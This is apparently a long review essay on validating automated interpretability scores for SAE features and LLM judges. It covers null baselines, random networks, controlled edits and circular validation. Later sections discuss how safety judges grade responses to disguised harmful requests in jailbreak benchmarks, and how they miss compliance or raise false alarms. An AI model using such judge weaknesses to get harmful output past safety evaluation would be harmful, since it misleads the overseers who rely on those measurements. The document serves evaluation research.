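The shortcut came from how the software marked tokens. In an active text, it marked the tokens on which the feature's activity was at least 30% of the maximum for that text. An inactive text has no activity, so the software marked a fixed number of tokens at random positions. It based that number on the average count of active tokens in active texts, including weakly active tokens below the 30% threshold. As a result, inactive texts had 3.6 marks on average, while active texts had 1.9.

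If every inactive text in a test has four marks, a rule can accept any text with a different number of marks and reject the rest. Chen applied this rule to 1,001 tests of 500 features from GPT-2. The rule's balanced accuracy was 0.969, compared with 0.838 for the LLM scorers that had read the explanations. Neuronpedia doesn't store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them by rerunning the software.

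The comparison favors the rule, because Chen gave the rule the number of marks in the inactive texts, which the software had calculated from the feature's real activity. A version without this information accepts any text with fewer marks than the largest number in the test. This version still beat the LLM scorers on 500 new features, by 0.902 to 0.844. On a newer model with only 27 stored tests, the result was inconclusive.

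OpenAI's simulation data have a similar weakness. The files list each neuron's five most activating passages first. Chen predicted full activity on every word of those five passages and no activity on any other passage, and the average correlation with real activity was 0.227 over 400 neurons. GPT-4's word-by-word predictions, made from the explanations, reached only 0.160. GPT-4 didn't see the order of the passages, so it could not have used this shortcut. But the result shows that a method can score fairly well on these data just by distinguishing the activating passages from the random ones, without knowing which words in them matter.

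The LLM scorers may not have used the shortcut in the fuzzing tests either. Chen rebuilt those tests so that active and inactive texts had the same patterns of marks. The counting rule's score fell to 0.499, but a Llama model's score changed by only 0.001, so it probably hadn't been counting marks. The evidence on another scorer, Gemini 2.0 Flash, is less clear. It accepted active texts 24 percentage points less often when the central token, where activity usually peaks in these tests, was unmarked. It may have responded to the position of the marks, or those texts may have been harder.

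Chen did not show that any published ranking of features or SAEs is wrong. In one published comparison, two SAEs differed by 0.03, and removing the shortcut changed that gap by only 0.004. Another test, for whether position cues had reordered the features, showed no clear sign that they had. This is weak reassurance, because the test missed such a cue in all 200 trials when Chen planted one.

The simplest null case replaces a feature's explanation with another feature's. Chen cut new passages from web text at random points, so that position would not hint at the activity, and had a commercial model called Jev predict the activity of 49 features. The average correlation was 0.331 with the real explanations and 0.013 with shuffled ones. With a small open model, the correlations were 0.194 and 0.019. The explanations therefore contain information about their features, though a correlation of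 0.331 leaves most of the variation in activity unpredicted.

Chen proposes counting a score as evidence for an explanation only if it beats the score of the best rule that ignores the explanation, and a shuffled explanation's score does not. This seems a reasonable minimum, since both checks take little effort. But an explanation that is too broad can still pass, as "the word 'stop'" would in most tests.

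### Explaining a random network

Shuffling shows whether a score depends on the explanation. Researchers can test whether the score also depends on anything the network learned by replacing the network with an untrained one. Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) did this in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, using Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They trained SAEs on the normal models and on copies whose weights were replaced with random numbers of the same average size and spread. They then ran the standard pipeline on 100 features from each SAE.

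The fuzzing scores for the trained and random networks overlapped in the largest model, but the random networks scored lower in the smallest. An earlier study of a single-layer network also found that explanation scores could separate trained from random networks, so this separation seems to be weaker in larger models.

Heap and colleagues also tested a control with much less structure. Language models first turn each word into a list of numbers that is the same every time the word appears. The control replaced this list with new random numbers at every occurrence, so the network could not recognize words, and fuzzing scores fell to about chance.

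The control suggests why random networks score so well. Text already has a structure in which only a few of many possible things, such as particular words, are present at a time. Let z be a list that records which of them are present, and let D be a table that gives each one a direction in the network's activity. The activity is then x = Dz. A random layer multiplies this by a table of random weights, W:

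Wx = (WD)z

Multiplying x by W changes the directions but leaves the list z unchanged. An SAE that looks for a few active directions at a time could therefore find them in Wx about as easily as in x. Real networks also contain steps that are not simple multiplication, but in small simulations Heap and colleagues found that random networks still preserved this structure and may have sharpened it. They leave open whether this fully explains their results.

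If an explanation only has to describe when a feature is active, many of the explanations of random networks are correct. A feature that is active only on the word "river" is correctly labeled "the word 'river'", whether or not training produced it. The scores would mislead only someone who took them as evidence that the network had learned a concept, but researchers often explain features to find such evidence.

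Heap and colleagues found that trained and random networks do differ in how many different tokens activate a feature. In trained networks, features in later layers respond to a wider variety of tokens than those in earlier layers, as expected of more abstract concepts, while in random networks they still respond to only one or a few. A researcher who wants to show that a network has learned something abstract could therefore discard features that respond to a single word and compare the rest with features from a random network.

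### SAEs with random parts

Another null case keeps the trained network but prevents the SAE from learning properly. An SAE has an encoder, which determines when each feature is active, and a decoder, which gives each feature a direction in the network's activity. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) set one of these parts to random values, then froze it or let it change only slightly while the rest of the SAE trained as usual. Most of their experiments used Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, and SAEs with 73,728 features.

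To score the explanations, the researchers had GPT-4o mini judge whether each feature was active in each of 100 texts, half of which did activate it. GPT-4o mini was right 90% of the time for features from the fully trained SAEs and 87% of the time for features from the partly random ones. They also looked for the single feature that best predicted something about a text, such as its language or whether a review was positive. This feature's accuracy was 0.72 for the fully trained SAEs and 0.69 for the partly random ones.

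The 87% is less damaging than it first appears. It is close to the result for the mildest baseline, in which each decoder direction starts at random and can move until its cosine similarity with the starting direction falls to 0.8. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.) At that limit, 36% of the direction's squared length can be new, since 1 − 0.8² = 0.36. That leaves a lot of room for learning, because the activity of a Gemma 2 2B layer has 2,304 dimensions, and two random directions in such a space have a cosine similarity of around 0.02. The encoder is also free to learn, and it determines when a feature is active, which the explanation score depends on.

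Freezing the encoder is a harder test. Each feature then responds to a random pattern in the network's activity, and training can adjust only how strong the match must be. Only about 30% of these features scored above 0.7, so explanation scores do fall when the features themselves are random. But in an SAE of this size, 30% would still be more than 20,000 features. One of Korznikov and colleagues' examples from a frozen encoder even had a fairly abstract explanation.

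They also tested how many known directions SAEs could recover from artificial data made from 3,200 random directions in a 100-dimensional space, with about 20 active at a time. They gave each SAE the correct number of features. In the more realistic version, some directions appeared thousands of times more often than others. All four types of SAE reproduced about 71% of the variation in the data, but three of them recovered only 7% to 9% of the directions. The fourth, TopK, recovered 43%. When every direction was equally common, TopK recovered 99.9% and the others almost none.

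The SAEs recovered mainly the most common directions, which helps explain how they could reproduce so much of the data while missing most of the list. At the frequencies used in the experiment, the most common 8% of directions account for about 55% of the activity. An SAE that found only those would capture much of what the network usually does, but it would be poor at finding rare behaviors, which presumably include many that safety researchers want to find.

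Korznikov and colleagues present their results as a criticism of how researchers evaluate SAEs, not of SAEs themselves. That seems right. A new type of SAE that clearly beats the partly random versions would have better evidence in its favor than one that merely scores 90%.

### Repeating the pipeline

Even a score that beats its null cases is of little use if it changes when someone repeats the test. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (Van der Ben, Roch and colleagues, 2026) scored sets of about 250 features from each of two language models, changing one part of the pipeline at a time. The table shows the intraclass correlations for the smaller model, Pythia-160M. An intraclass correlation is the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features.

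| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice of texts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 |
| Source of the texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 |
| Model that wrote the explanation | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| Wording of the explanation | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 |

The simulation scores of individual features varied so much between random sets of texts from the same source that they were almost meaningless. The ten highest-scoring features on one set overlapped with the ten highest-scoring on another about as much as two random selections would. Fuzzing scores changed substantially even when the explanation was only reworded, although a test of its meaning should not depend on the wording. Some of the variation between sources may be real, since a feature for computer code should score differently on Wikipedia, but the scores also differed between two general collections of web text.

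These choices affected scores more than the type of SAE did. For simulation on Pythia-160M, the random choice of texts accounted for 59% of the variation and the type of SAE for less than 7%. SAE type accounted for at most 11% in any test. That was for detection on the larger model, where the source of the texts accounted for 50%. Van der Ben and colleagues conclude that differences between papers may reflect their pipelines more than their SAEs.

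This conclusion holds for comparisons between papers but is too pessimistic for comparisons within one. The percentages describe the scores of single features, while people who compare SAEs usually average over many. Averaging over 250 features cuts independent random variation to about a sixteenth, so even a small difference between two SAEs could show up clearly if the same team scored both in the same way. But averaging can't remove a shift that affects every feature. The average simulation score on Pythia-160M ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 depending on where the texts came from, so a difference of that size between two papers could easily have nothing to do with their SAEs.

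Averages can also hide which explanations are bad. Zhang and Wang examined hundreds of SAEs and found that the features that contributed the most activity were systematically harder to interpret than the rest. In a typical SAE, the ten most frequently active features out of thousands supplied 7.8% of the activity on a given input. An ordinary average gives these features the same weight as ones that are almost never active.

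### Changing the feature

All the scores so far test whether an explanation predicts when a feature is active, not whether the feature affects what the model does. A feature might be active on every mention of a year without the model using it to reason about dates. To find out, researchers can change the feature's activity and see whether the model's output changes as the explanation implies.

Huang and colleagues tested OpenAI's explanations this way. Suppose a neuron is labeled as representing years, and the model correctly completes "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researchers run the model on "The year after 2000 is", record the neuron's activity, and insert it while the model processes the sentence about 2023. If the model relies on this neuron for the year, it should now answer 2001.

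They never found a single neuron for which such a swap worked. They then swapped many neurons at once, starting with those whose explanations best matched a concept such as verbs or places. For most tasks, with numbers the exception, this worked no better than swapping the same number of random neurons. Choosing neurons by how closely their activity tracked the relevant words worked much better, so some of the neurons affected the output, but the explanations were poor at identifying them.

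The problem may lie partly with the neurons rather than the explanations. If a network spreads the idea of a year over hundreds of neurons, changing one of them should have very little effect, however accurate its explanation is. SAE features are supposed to avoid this problem by capturing a concept in a single feature.

Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, test whether an explanation describes both what activates a feature and how the feature affects the model's output. For the input score, a language model reads the explanation and writes five sentences that should activate the feature and five that should not. The explanation passes if the feature is more active, on average, on the first five. For the output score, the researchers amplify the feature while the model continues openings such as "I think",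 and do the same with two random features. A judge reads the explanation and the three sets of text and has to pick the set that came from the explained feature, which a random guess would get right a third of the time.

One feature in the study was active on sentences about business competition, but turning it up made the model write about war. Together, these observations suggest that the feature promotes the word "war" in phrases such as "trade war" and "bidding war", which is a better explanation than either observation gives alone.

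Explanations written the usual way, from texts that activate the feature, did worse on outputs. For SAE features from one set of layers in Gemma 2 2B, their output score was 49%, compared with 55% to 57% for explanations written from the words that the feature makes more likely. Giving the explainer both kinds of evidence also raised the input score from about 57% to 67%. The output scores are noisy, and all are well below 100%, so even the better explanations often failed to identify a feature's effect.

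Input scores aren't comparable between neurons and SAE features. Most neurons have some activity on any sentence, so a meaningless explanation would pass about half the time by luck. The same explanation would fail for a typical SAE feature, which would be inactive on all ten sentences. So the 86% input score for ordinary explanations of neurons in a Llama model doesn't show that those neurons were easier to explain than the SAE features, which scored 57%.

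More recent explainers do better on inputs than on outputs. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) compared several of them on two layers in each of three models. In one layer of Gemma 2 9B, GPT-5's explanations had an input score of 77%, against 63% for Neuronpedia's standard explanations, but both had an output score of 63%. The researchers then trained their own explainer, rewarding it when sentences based on its explanations activated the feature. This reward is close to what the input score measures, so the output score is a fairer test of their explainer. On that score, it beat the best rival in five of the six layers, by between 1 and 8 percentage points. In the sixth, from a larger model, every explainer scored between 33% and 40%, barely above chance.

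In one of their examples, GPT-5 described a feature as responding to third-person verbs ending in "-s", which sounds convincing but is wrong. A sentence full of such verbs ("The analyst checks the figures twice before she signs the report...") did not activate the feature, which responds to the word "Hates" in film titles.

Paulo and colleagues found a slight negative correlation between a feature's fuzzing score and how well an explanation predicted the effect of changing the feature. A low fuzzing score alone is therefore a poor reason to discard a feature, because the feature may still have a simple effect on the output, as the "reputation" feature does.

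Causal tests need null cases too. Paulo and colleagues included two, a random SAE and a trained SAE with shuffled explanations, and both scored lower than the real explanations. In a different causal test, Korznikov and colleagues used their partly random SAEs to try to edit one fact, such as making the model place Paris in Japan, without changing related facts, such as that people in Paris speak French. The partly random SAEs scored 0.73 and the fully trained ones 0.72. In that test, a training process chooses which of the thousands of features to change, so it can find a combination that works even if no single feature has a clear meaning. A good result therefore shows that the features are useful together, but it doesn't support the explanation of any one of them.

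## Testing an LLM judge with controlled edits and unfamiliar inputs

Null cases can also test LLM judges. If a researcher turns a paragraph into a bulleted list without changing its claims, a judge of its accuracy should give the same verdict. But a judge that gave every text the same verdict would pass this test, so the researcher also needs edits that should change the verdict, such as reversing the paragraph's conclusion. These edits can expose mistakes even when nobody knows the right verdict on the original. If an edit reverses whether a claim is true and a yes-or-no judge gives both versions the same verdict, one of those verdicts must be wrong.

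### Invariance and sensitivity to change

Chen and colleagues, who study whether judges notice overreaching scientific claims, measure both responses:

S (invariance) = share of harmless edits that leave the verdict unchanged

R (sensitivity to change) = share of meaningful edits that change the verdict

R differs from the sensitivity in the two-by-two table. A good judge needs both a high S and a high R, because a useless judge can score perfectly on either one alone.

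| Judge | S | R | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always gives the same verdict | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Changes its verdict after any edit | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Tosses a coin each time | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Responds only to meaningful edits | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Averaging S and R hides which kind of failure a judge has. With 80% of the weight on S, the judge that always gives the same verdict would score 0.8. Most earlier tests of LLM judges measured only S, by changing things like length, formatting or the order of the answers. Chen and colleagues prove that S puts no limit on R in either direction, so those tests could not show whether judges notice changes that matter.

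Many judges give a score, and the researcher chooses a cutoff for turning scores into verdicts. A cutoff that ignores small differences in score raises S and lowers R, so comparing two judges' R is fair only if their S is similar.

### Overreaching scientific claims

Chen and colleagues started with scientific sentences that claimed no more than their evidence supported, then edited them. Some edits widened the claim's scope, for example from one river basin to all river basins. Others made the claim stronger without widening it, for example by changing "may improve" to "improves". A third group changed only the sentence's formatting, word order or formality.

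One language model wrote the edits, and a model from a different family checked that they preserved the facts and style. The judges came from other families, so that none graded text from its own family, which it might favor. Three people then read each pair of sentences without knowing which was the original, and decided whether either claimed more than the evidence supported. Any two readers agreed on about 85% of the 478 pairs. The researchers kept 246 of the 288 edits meant to overstate a claim and 96 of the 190 meant to be harmless.

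In the first batch of 46 edits meant to be harmless, people thought that about two-thirds had changed how much the sentence claimed. The model writing them had padded sentences with phrases like "as is often observed", which add a claim of their own. Relying on a model to confirm the meaningful edits would have limited the test to changes that a language model could already detect. In an early version, a model rejected all 12 edits that strengthened a claim, each time on the grounds that the wording had changed but the change didn't matter.

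The researchers tested seven judges, setting each judge's cutoff so that S was at least 0.90. The table shows how often the verdicts changed, averaged over the judges.

| Edit | Should the verdict change? | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|---|
| Strengthen a quantifier ("some" to "all") | Yes (scope) | 44.5% |
| Extend the claim to another field | Yes (scope) | 44.5% |
| Present one observation as a general fact | Yes (scope) | 35.8% |
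| Widen the population | Yes (scope) | 29.9% |
| Remove a condition | Yes (strength) | 37.9% |
| Add a word such as "substantially" | Yes (strength) | 23.5% |
| Remove a hedge such as "may" | Yes (strength) | 21.0% |
| Reorder clauses | No | 8.4% |
| Make the style more formal | No | 5.3% |
| Change the formatting | No | 2.9% |

On average, the judges changed their verdicts after about 32% of meaningful edits (R = 0.319) and 5.5% of harmless ones (S = 0.945), so they responded to the construct but missed about two-thirds of the changes. The best judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, had an R of 0.56. The two judges with the highest S had the lowest R, at 0.17 and 0.09, so picking a judge for its consistency would have meant picking one of the worst. This may be partly because these two judges' cutoffs ignored more small differences than the others' did.

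All seven judges detected changes in scope more often than changes in strength (0.38 versus 0.26 on average), though for one judge the gap was only 0.003. Length doesn't seem to explain the gap, because the two kinds of edit changed the text's length by similar amounts. The categories overlap, since judges detected a missing condition more often than a change to a wider population. A different grouping, which the researchers tried after seeing the results, explained more of the variation between types of edit.

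S probably makes the judges look better than they are. Two kinds of supposedly harmless edit made sentences longer, and the researchers dropped both because the people labeling them disagreed too often about whether adding descriptive detail changes the claim. The remaining harmless edits therefore provide little evidence about whether padding sways these judges, although length is one of the best-known influences on LLM judges. R may be too low, because a judge could notice that a claim had become stronger without changing its score enough to cross the cutoff.

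The test also covers only one construct in single English sentences, and the judges were small or inexpensive models. The sentences came from four scientific domains, but the paper doesn't give separate results for each. Judges may be much better at noticing when a factual error appears in an essay or when an answer becomes dangerous. To find out, researchers would need small edits that people agree should change those verdicts, and such edits may not exist for some constructs. Chen and colleagues also predict that letting several judges vote could raise S without raising R, but they haven't tested this.

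### Edits to the instructions

Researchers can also keep the item the same and edit the judge's instructions. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (Weng, Feng and Xie, 2026) did this with judges that read a record of an AI agent's actions and a written safety policy, then decide whether the agent behaved safely. Some rewrites of the policy changed the wording or moved an exception, and three people certified that the meaning was the same. Other rewrites made a strict policy lenient.

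Some verdicts change even when a judge reads exactly the same prompt again, so the researchers subtracted that rate:

excess changes = share of verdicts that change after a rewrite − share that change on a rerun

For example, if 12% of verdicts change after a rewrite and 8% change on a rerun, the rewrite accounts for only 4 percentage points. For the four small judges in the main test, rewrites with the same meaning changed up to 9.1 percentage points more verdicts than reruns did. Switching from a strict policy to a lenient one changed 32% to 71% of verdicts, nearly always from "unsafe" to "safe".

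Weng and colleagues conclude that the judges respond about as strongly to meaningless changes as to meaningful ones. This seems overstated, because the effect of leniency was much larger and more consistent. But a 9-point effect is still a problem if two teams word the same policy differently and compare their results. A larger model, GPT-5.6, showed no excess changes. *JudgeSense* (2026) made a similar comparison for 25 judges and found that rewording the request reduced agreement on all four of its tasks. The loss was largest when judges scored on an ordered scale, at 0.181, compared with 0.057 on the next most affected task.

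### Labels inherited from how an item was made

Researchers usually validate a judge by comparing its verdicts with a benchmark's labels, but this can miss a low R. Suppose a researcher asks a model to write one careful and one careless answer to each question, then labels them "good" and "bad" based on how they were made, without reading them. The labels may all be correct, but if the careless answers are usually longer, a judge that favors short answers would score well without detecting any mistakes.

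Chen and colleagues checked for such shortcuts by training simple classifiers on an answer's length, punctuation and short strings of letters. Like the explanation-free rules for scoring features, these classifiers show how high a score is possible without the information the test is supposed to require. They picked the preferred answer in 99.6% of pairs in an earlier dataset with inherited labels, which some of the same researchers had built.

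In the paper, classifiers using surface features reproduced 54.7% of the labels in RM-Bench, 62.4% in both versions of RewardBench, and 67.4% in MT-Bench. Guessing would get 50% on each. The paper reports a range of 55% to 67% for five public datasets, but that range leaves out the fifth, HelpSteer2, which rates answers one at a time instead of in pairs. The classifiers did only slightly better than chance on it. The surface features include short strings of letters, which carry some information about content, so these figures may slightly overstate what style alone can predict.

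RewardBench kept preferred answers from being generally longer, so that a judge couldn't score well just by choosing the longer answer. But this meant the preferred answers tended to be shorter, and choosing the shorter answer was right 59.7% of the time. RM-Bench avoided shortcuts best, probably because it presents each answer in three styles, so good and bad answers both appear in every style.

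MT-Bench's result is harder to interpret. Its labels are votes by people who compared the answers, so they aren't inherited, yet surface features predicted them better than they predicted the labels of any other public dataset. People may prefer longer answers for their length, or the longer answers may be better.

The results don't show that judges use these shortcuts. A judge that agrees with 90% of RewardBench's labels must be using more than length. But 65% agreement would be weak evidence that a judge understands the answers, since a classifier that uses only surface features gets 62%. Chen and colleagues recommend reporting how far people's agreement with the labels exceeds that of the best surface classifier, because only scores within that gap can show that a judge recognizes the construct. If people agree with 80% of the labels and the classifier with 67%, the gap is just 13 points.

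### Identical and empty answers

Another simple null case is to give a judge two identical answers and ask which is better. If ties are allowed, the judge should declare one. *LLM Judges Have Dark Current* (Usami, Hara and colleagues, 2026) calls a judge's preference between identical answers "dark current", after the small current a light sensor produces even in complete darkness.

When a judge compares two identical answers, the result can depend heavily on what the answers contain. In one test, a small Llama model declared a tie for all 40 pairs of ordinary text, but it picked a winner for all 40 pairs of empty answers and all 40 pairs that contained only spaces. Combining these results gives a failure rate of 67%, although the model never failed on ordinary text and all 80 failures came from two prompts that the researchers repeated. A system that rejects empty answers before judging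 would avoid this problem.

A judge that passes the test on ordinary text can still have other biases. The same Llama model compared 60 pairs of equally good but differently worded answers, judging each pair once in each order. In 58 pairs, it chose the answer in the same position both times.

A small test with no failures also leaves some uncertainty. If a judge shows no preference in n independent pairs, the upper 95% limit on its true failure rate is

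1 − 0.05^(1/n)

This is 7.2% for 40 pairs and 2.9% for 102. Usami and colleagues used 102 items from RewardBench 2, showing each judge a pair of identical answers and a pair in which the benchmark preferred one answer. They tried neutral and stricter instructions.

| Judge | Instructions | Preferences between identical answers | Chose the benchmark's preferred answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 82% |
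| Qwen2.5-32B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 59% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 87% |
| Qwen3.6-35B | Strict | 0 of 102 | 79% |
| Qwen3.8 | Neutral | 0 of 102 | 91% |
| Qwen3.8 | Strict | 0 of 102 | 90% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Neutral | 2 of 102 | 89% |
| gpt-oss-120b | Strict | 0 of 102 | 87% |

With strict instructions, Qwen2.5 always called identical answers a tie, but it often failed to pick the better of two different ones. In 204 comparisons, the strict instructions raised its ties from 1 to 67 and cut its wrong choices from 35 to 16. This is an improvement only if a needless tie does less than about a quarter as much harm as a wrong choice. Only gpt-oss-120b ever preferred one of two identical answers, yet it picked the benchmark's preferred answer more often than Qwen2.5 or Qwen3.6 did.

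Averages can also hide a judge's weakness. With strict instructions, another Qwen model showed no preference in 485 pairs of identical answers and chose the benchmark's preferred answer 80% of the time overall. But on items that tested whether an answer followed precise instructions, it chose the preferred answer only 38% of the time.

In these tests, "better" means that the benchmark labeled the answer as better, and that label could be wrong. Usami and colleagues avoided this problem in a test on computer code. For each of 96 small tasks, they had a correct program, an equivalent one written differently, and a faulty one. They ran every program on every input in a limited range to confirm which ones were correct. Three judges declared a tie every time the programs were identical or equivalent. Two of them, Qwen3.8 and gpt-oss-120b, also chose the correct program over the faulty one 95%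 to 100% of the time. So LLM judges can be high on both S and R, at least for simple programs built from eight templates.

### Safety judges on adversarial responses

Developers test a model's safeguards by disguising harmful requests and seeing whether the model still refuses. An LLM judge usually decides whether each response is harmful, and researchers publish the share of attempts or requests that succeeded. *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) argues that people have validated these judges on responses quite unlike those in such tests. Disguised prompts can produce strange or garbled text, each model has its own style, and some subjects are harder to judge than others. Propaganda, for example, may be harder to recognize than explicit violence.

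The study collected responses from four models to 100 harmful requests, using five kinds of adversarial prompting. People rated 6,642 of the responses from 1 (a clear refusal) to 5 (full compliance), and the researchers counted 3 or more as harmful. On a sample with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four widely used judges were only slightly more accurate than chance. Changing the cutoff didn't help much. On one model's responses, the AUROC of the judge JailJudge ranged from 0.48 to 0.64, depending on the kind of prompting. Combining judges didn't help much either, because on some requests they agreed almost unanimously and were still usually wrong.

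These figures describe the judges' accuracy only on responses that another judge had already flagged as harmful. The researchers had people rate only those responses to save effort, which left out most plain refusals. Suppose a judge correctly classifies 900 plain refusals out of 1,000 responses and gets 55 of the other 100 right. Its overall accuracy is 95.5%, even though it does little better than chance on the difficult responses. The high agreement in earlier studies and the near-chance result could therefore both be correct.

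Some of the disagreement may also come from different definitions of harm. The human scale measured whether the model was trying to comply, so a response could count as harmful even if its information was wrong. A judge using a different definition would disagree with the human ratings on such responses.

But the difficult responses matter most for success rates, because these rates count flagged responses. People considered only 1,437 of the 6,642 flagged responses harmful, or 22%. (The paper's text gives the harmful share as 78%, but according to its counts, that is the share not considered harmful.) *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrects for false alarms by multiplying each published rate by the judge's precision, the share of its flags that are right. If the published rate is 80% and 30% of the judge's flags are right, the corrected rate is 24%. In one comparison, the kind of prompting with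 the highest success rate before this correction had the lowest after it.

Researchers often make many attempts at each request and count the request as a success if the judge flags any response. False alarms therefore add up, as they did with Kutsyk and Zieliński's five descriptions per question. A judge that wrongly flags 2% of harmless responses has an 87% chance of flagging at least one out of 100. The study recommends collecting several flagged responses for each request before concluding that the safeguards failed. However, it corrects only for false alarms. People never saw the responses that the first judge passed, so the study can't show how many harmful ones that judge missed.

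### Graders that leave out a category

*The Missing Compliance Class* (Bin Safi, 2026) found that the main problem was missed harm. Eight LLM graders sorted the same responses to adversarial prompts into four categories: refusal, evasion, compliance with the harmful request, and gibberish. The table shows their labels for 900 responses from one model, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the reference.

| Grader | Refuse | Evade | Comply | Gibberish |
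|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (reference) | 644 | 121 | 128 | 7 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 607 | 114 | 179 | 0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 591 | 144 | 164 | 1 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 584 | 155 | 161 | 0 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 637 | 196 | 67 | 0 |
| Qwen3 8B | 610 | 239 | 51 | 0 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 558 | 334 | 8 | 0 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 720 | 180 | 0 | 0 |

Llama 3.1 8B agreed with the reference on 78% of the responses, even though it never used the "comply" label. A grader that labeled everything a refusal would have agreed on 72%. Of the 128 responses that the reference labeled as complying, Llama labeled 96 as evasive and 32 as refusals. The instructions described evasion partly through surface features such as disclaimers, which can also appear in responses that give harmful information. Bin Safi suggests that the smaller graders matched these features instead of judging the substance.

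The model's measured compliance rate was 0% with Llama 3.1 8B as the grader and 20% with Claude Opus 5. On responses from another model, the compliance rate ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending on the grader. The graders disagreed much less about how often the models did something other than refuse, with rates from 20% to 38% for the responses in the table.

The problem is easy to spot in the table without human labels. Bin Safi recommends that researchers always publish how many times a grader used each label. When several graders have labeled the same responses, a simple rule can identify suspicious counts. For each label that at least one grader gives to 10% or more of the responses, the rule flags any grader whose count is at most a third of the second-highest count. The second-highest count for "comply" is 164, and a third of that is about 55, so the rule flags Qwen3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and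 Llama 3.1 8B.

The comparison excludes graders that agree with the reference no more often than a grader that always gives the most common label. Using the second-highest count further protects against a grader that overuses a label. One weak grader labeled 435 of the other model's 900 responses as complying. Comparing against that number would have wrongly made Llama 3.3 70B look suspect, since it used the label 110 times.

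This check can't show which grader is right, and it would miss a category that every grader overlooks. The rule also didn't apply to one of the four sets of responses, because every grader labeled fewer than 10% of them as complying. The reference may have missed some compliance. In two small samples, human labels put the compliance rate at 27% and 28%, while the reference put it at 16.5% and 14.9%. But a grader with a plausible compliance rate could still have labeled the wrong responses as complying.

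### What the errors do to published rates

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, reports its judge's error rates on 859 responses with human labels. The judge passed 16.4% of the unsafe responses as safe and flagged 37.9% of the safe ones as unsafe. Nine people labeled the first 40 responses and agreed well on the final verdict, but only one person labeled the rest.

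A judge with these error rates would flag at least 37.9% of any set of responses, even if they were all safe. But in the benchmark, it flagged only 11.1% of responses to ordinary harmful requests and 18.7% of responses to disguised ones. The error rates measured on the labeled responses therefore can't hold for the benchmark's own responses, and they can't be used to work out how many of those were really unsafe. The labeled set came from only 15 requests and a different group of models, and it may have contained more borderline cases, which could explain the mismatch.

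MLCommons warns against treating its unsafe-response rates as precise. It grades systems mainly by dividing each one's rate by that of a reference system, which is meant to cancel some of the judge's errors. But false alarms don't cancel in a ratio. Suppose a judge catches 84% of unsafe responses and flags 10% of safe ones. If 10% of the reference system's responses are unsafe and 20% of another system's are, the judge flags 17.4% and 24.8% of their responses. The measured ratio is then 1.4 instead of 2, so the second system gets a grade of "Good" on the MLCommons scale instead of "Fair".

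The judge still ranks the two systems correctly in this example because it has the same error rates on both. If the safer system wrote in an unusual format and the judge flagged 20% of its safe responses, its measured rate would be 26.4%, making it look like the less safe system. Different error rates can also distort a comparison between one system's responses to ordinary and disguised requests. Three of the eight systems in the benchmark appeared safer when the requests were disguised. They may have recognized the disguise or failed to understand the request, but MLCommons notes that the judge may also have failed to understand their responses.

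## Finding circular validation

Human labels exposed many of the judges' errors in these tests, but they couldn't have done so if people had copied them from the judges. Validation is circular when labels and the evidence for them share a source, because the two can then agree even if the labels are wrong. This usually makes the results look better, which makes the problem hard to notice there, so researchers have to look for it in how they built the test.

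### Tracing each part of a test

A test of labels consists of the labels, the reference labels, the items and the scoring rule. A researcher can write down where each one came from and mark every source that appears more than once. The table shows this for an invented test of a classifier that flags flattery in chatbot answers.

| Part of the test | Where it came from | Shared source |
|---|---|---|
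| Labels | A classifier trained on Model A's labels | Model A |
| Reference labels | People who corrected Model A's labels | Model A |
| Test items | Answers by Model A, half of them written to flatter | Model A |
| Scoring rule | The cutoff with the highest accuracy on these items | The test items |

Suppose the classifier agrees with 95% of the reference labels, but Model A doesn't label praise for a hopeless business plan as flattery. The classifier has learned not to flag such praise, and Model A probably wrote few examples of it. The people correcting the labels may also have left those labels unchanged. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?* warns that people who correct a model's output can start approving it without checking. A human reference label is therefore much stronger evidence if the person chose it before seeing the model's label.

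Some shared sources are less obvious. AI judges from different companies make the same mistakes partly because they were trained on similar text. A model that names cell types was trained on the literature the experts use. When an item's label comes from how the item was made, the same process may also have shaped the item's style. For each shared source, the researcher should ask whether it could make a wrong label match its reference label.

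### Testing groups on the data that formed them

Circularity doesn't require a language model. Take 200 random numbers from one normal distribution, split them at the median into a "high" and a "low" group, and run a t-test for a difference between the groups. Their averages will be about 0.8 standard deviations above and below the middle, and the variance within each group will be about 0.36, so

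t = (0.8 + 0.8) / √(0.36 / 100 + 0.36 / 100) ≈ 19

There is only one kind of number here, yet t is 19, and a t of 2 is usually enough to call a difference significant. The result is misleading because the t-test assumes that nobody used the numbers to form the groups. Collecting more data makes the problem worse, and with 2,000 numbers t is nearly 60.

Neuroscientists call this double dipping. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* (Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues, 2009) demonstrated it with brain scans of people looking at pictures of objects. In one task, people judged whether the object was animate, and in the other, whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in one brain region revealed the type of object and the task. They used all the scans to select the points in the region whose activity differed between conditions, then trained a classifier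 on half of the scans and tested it on the other half. The classifier identified both the object type and the task more than 90% of the time.

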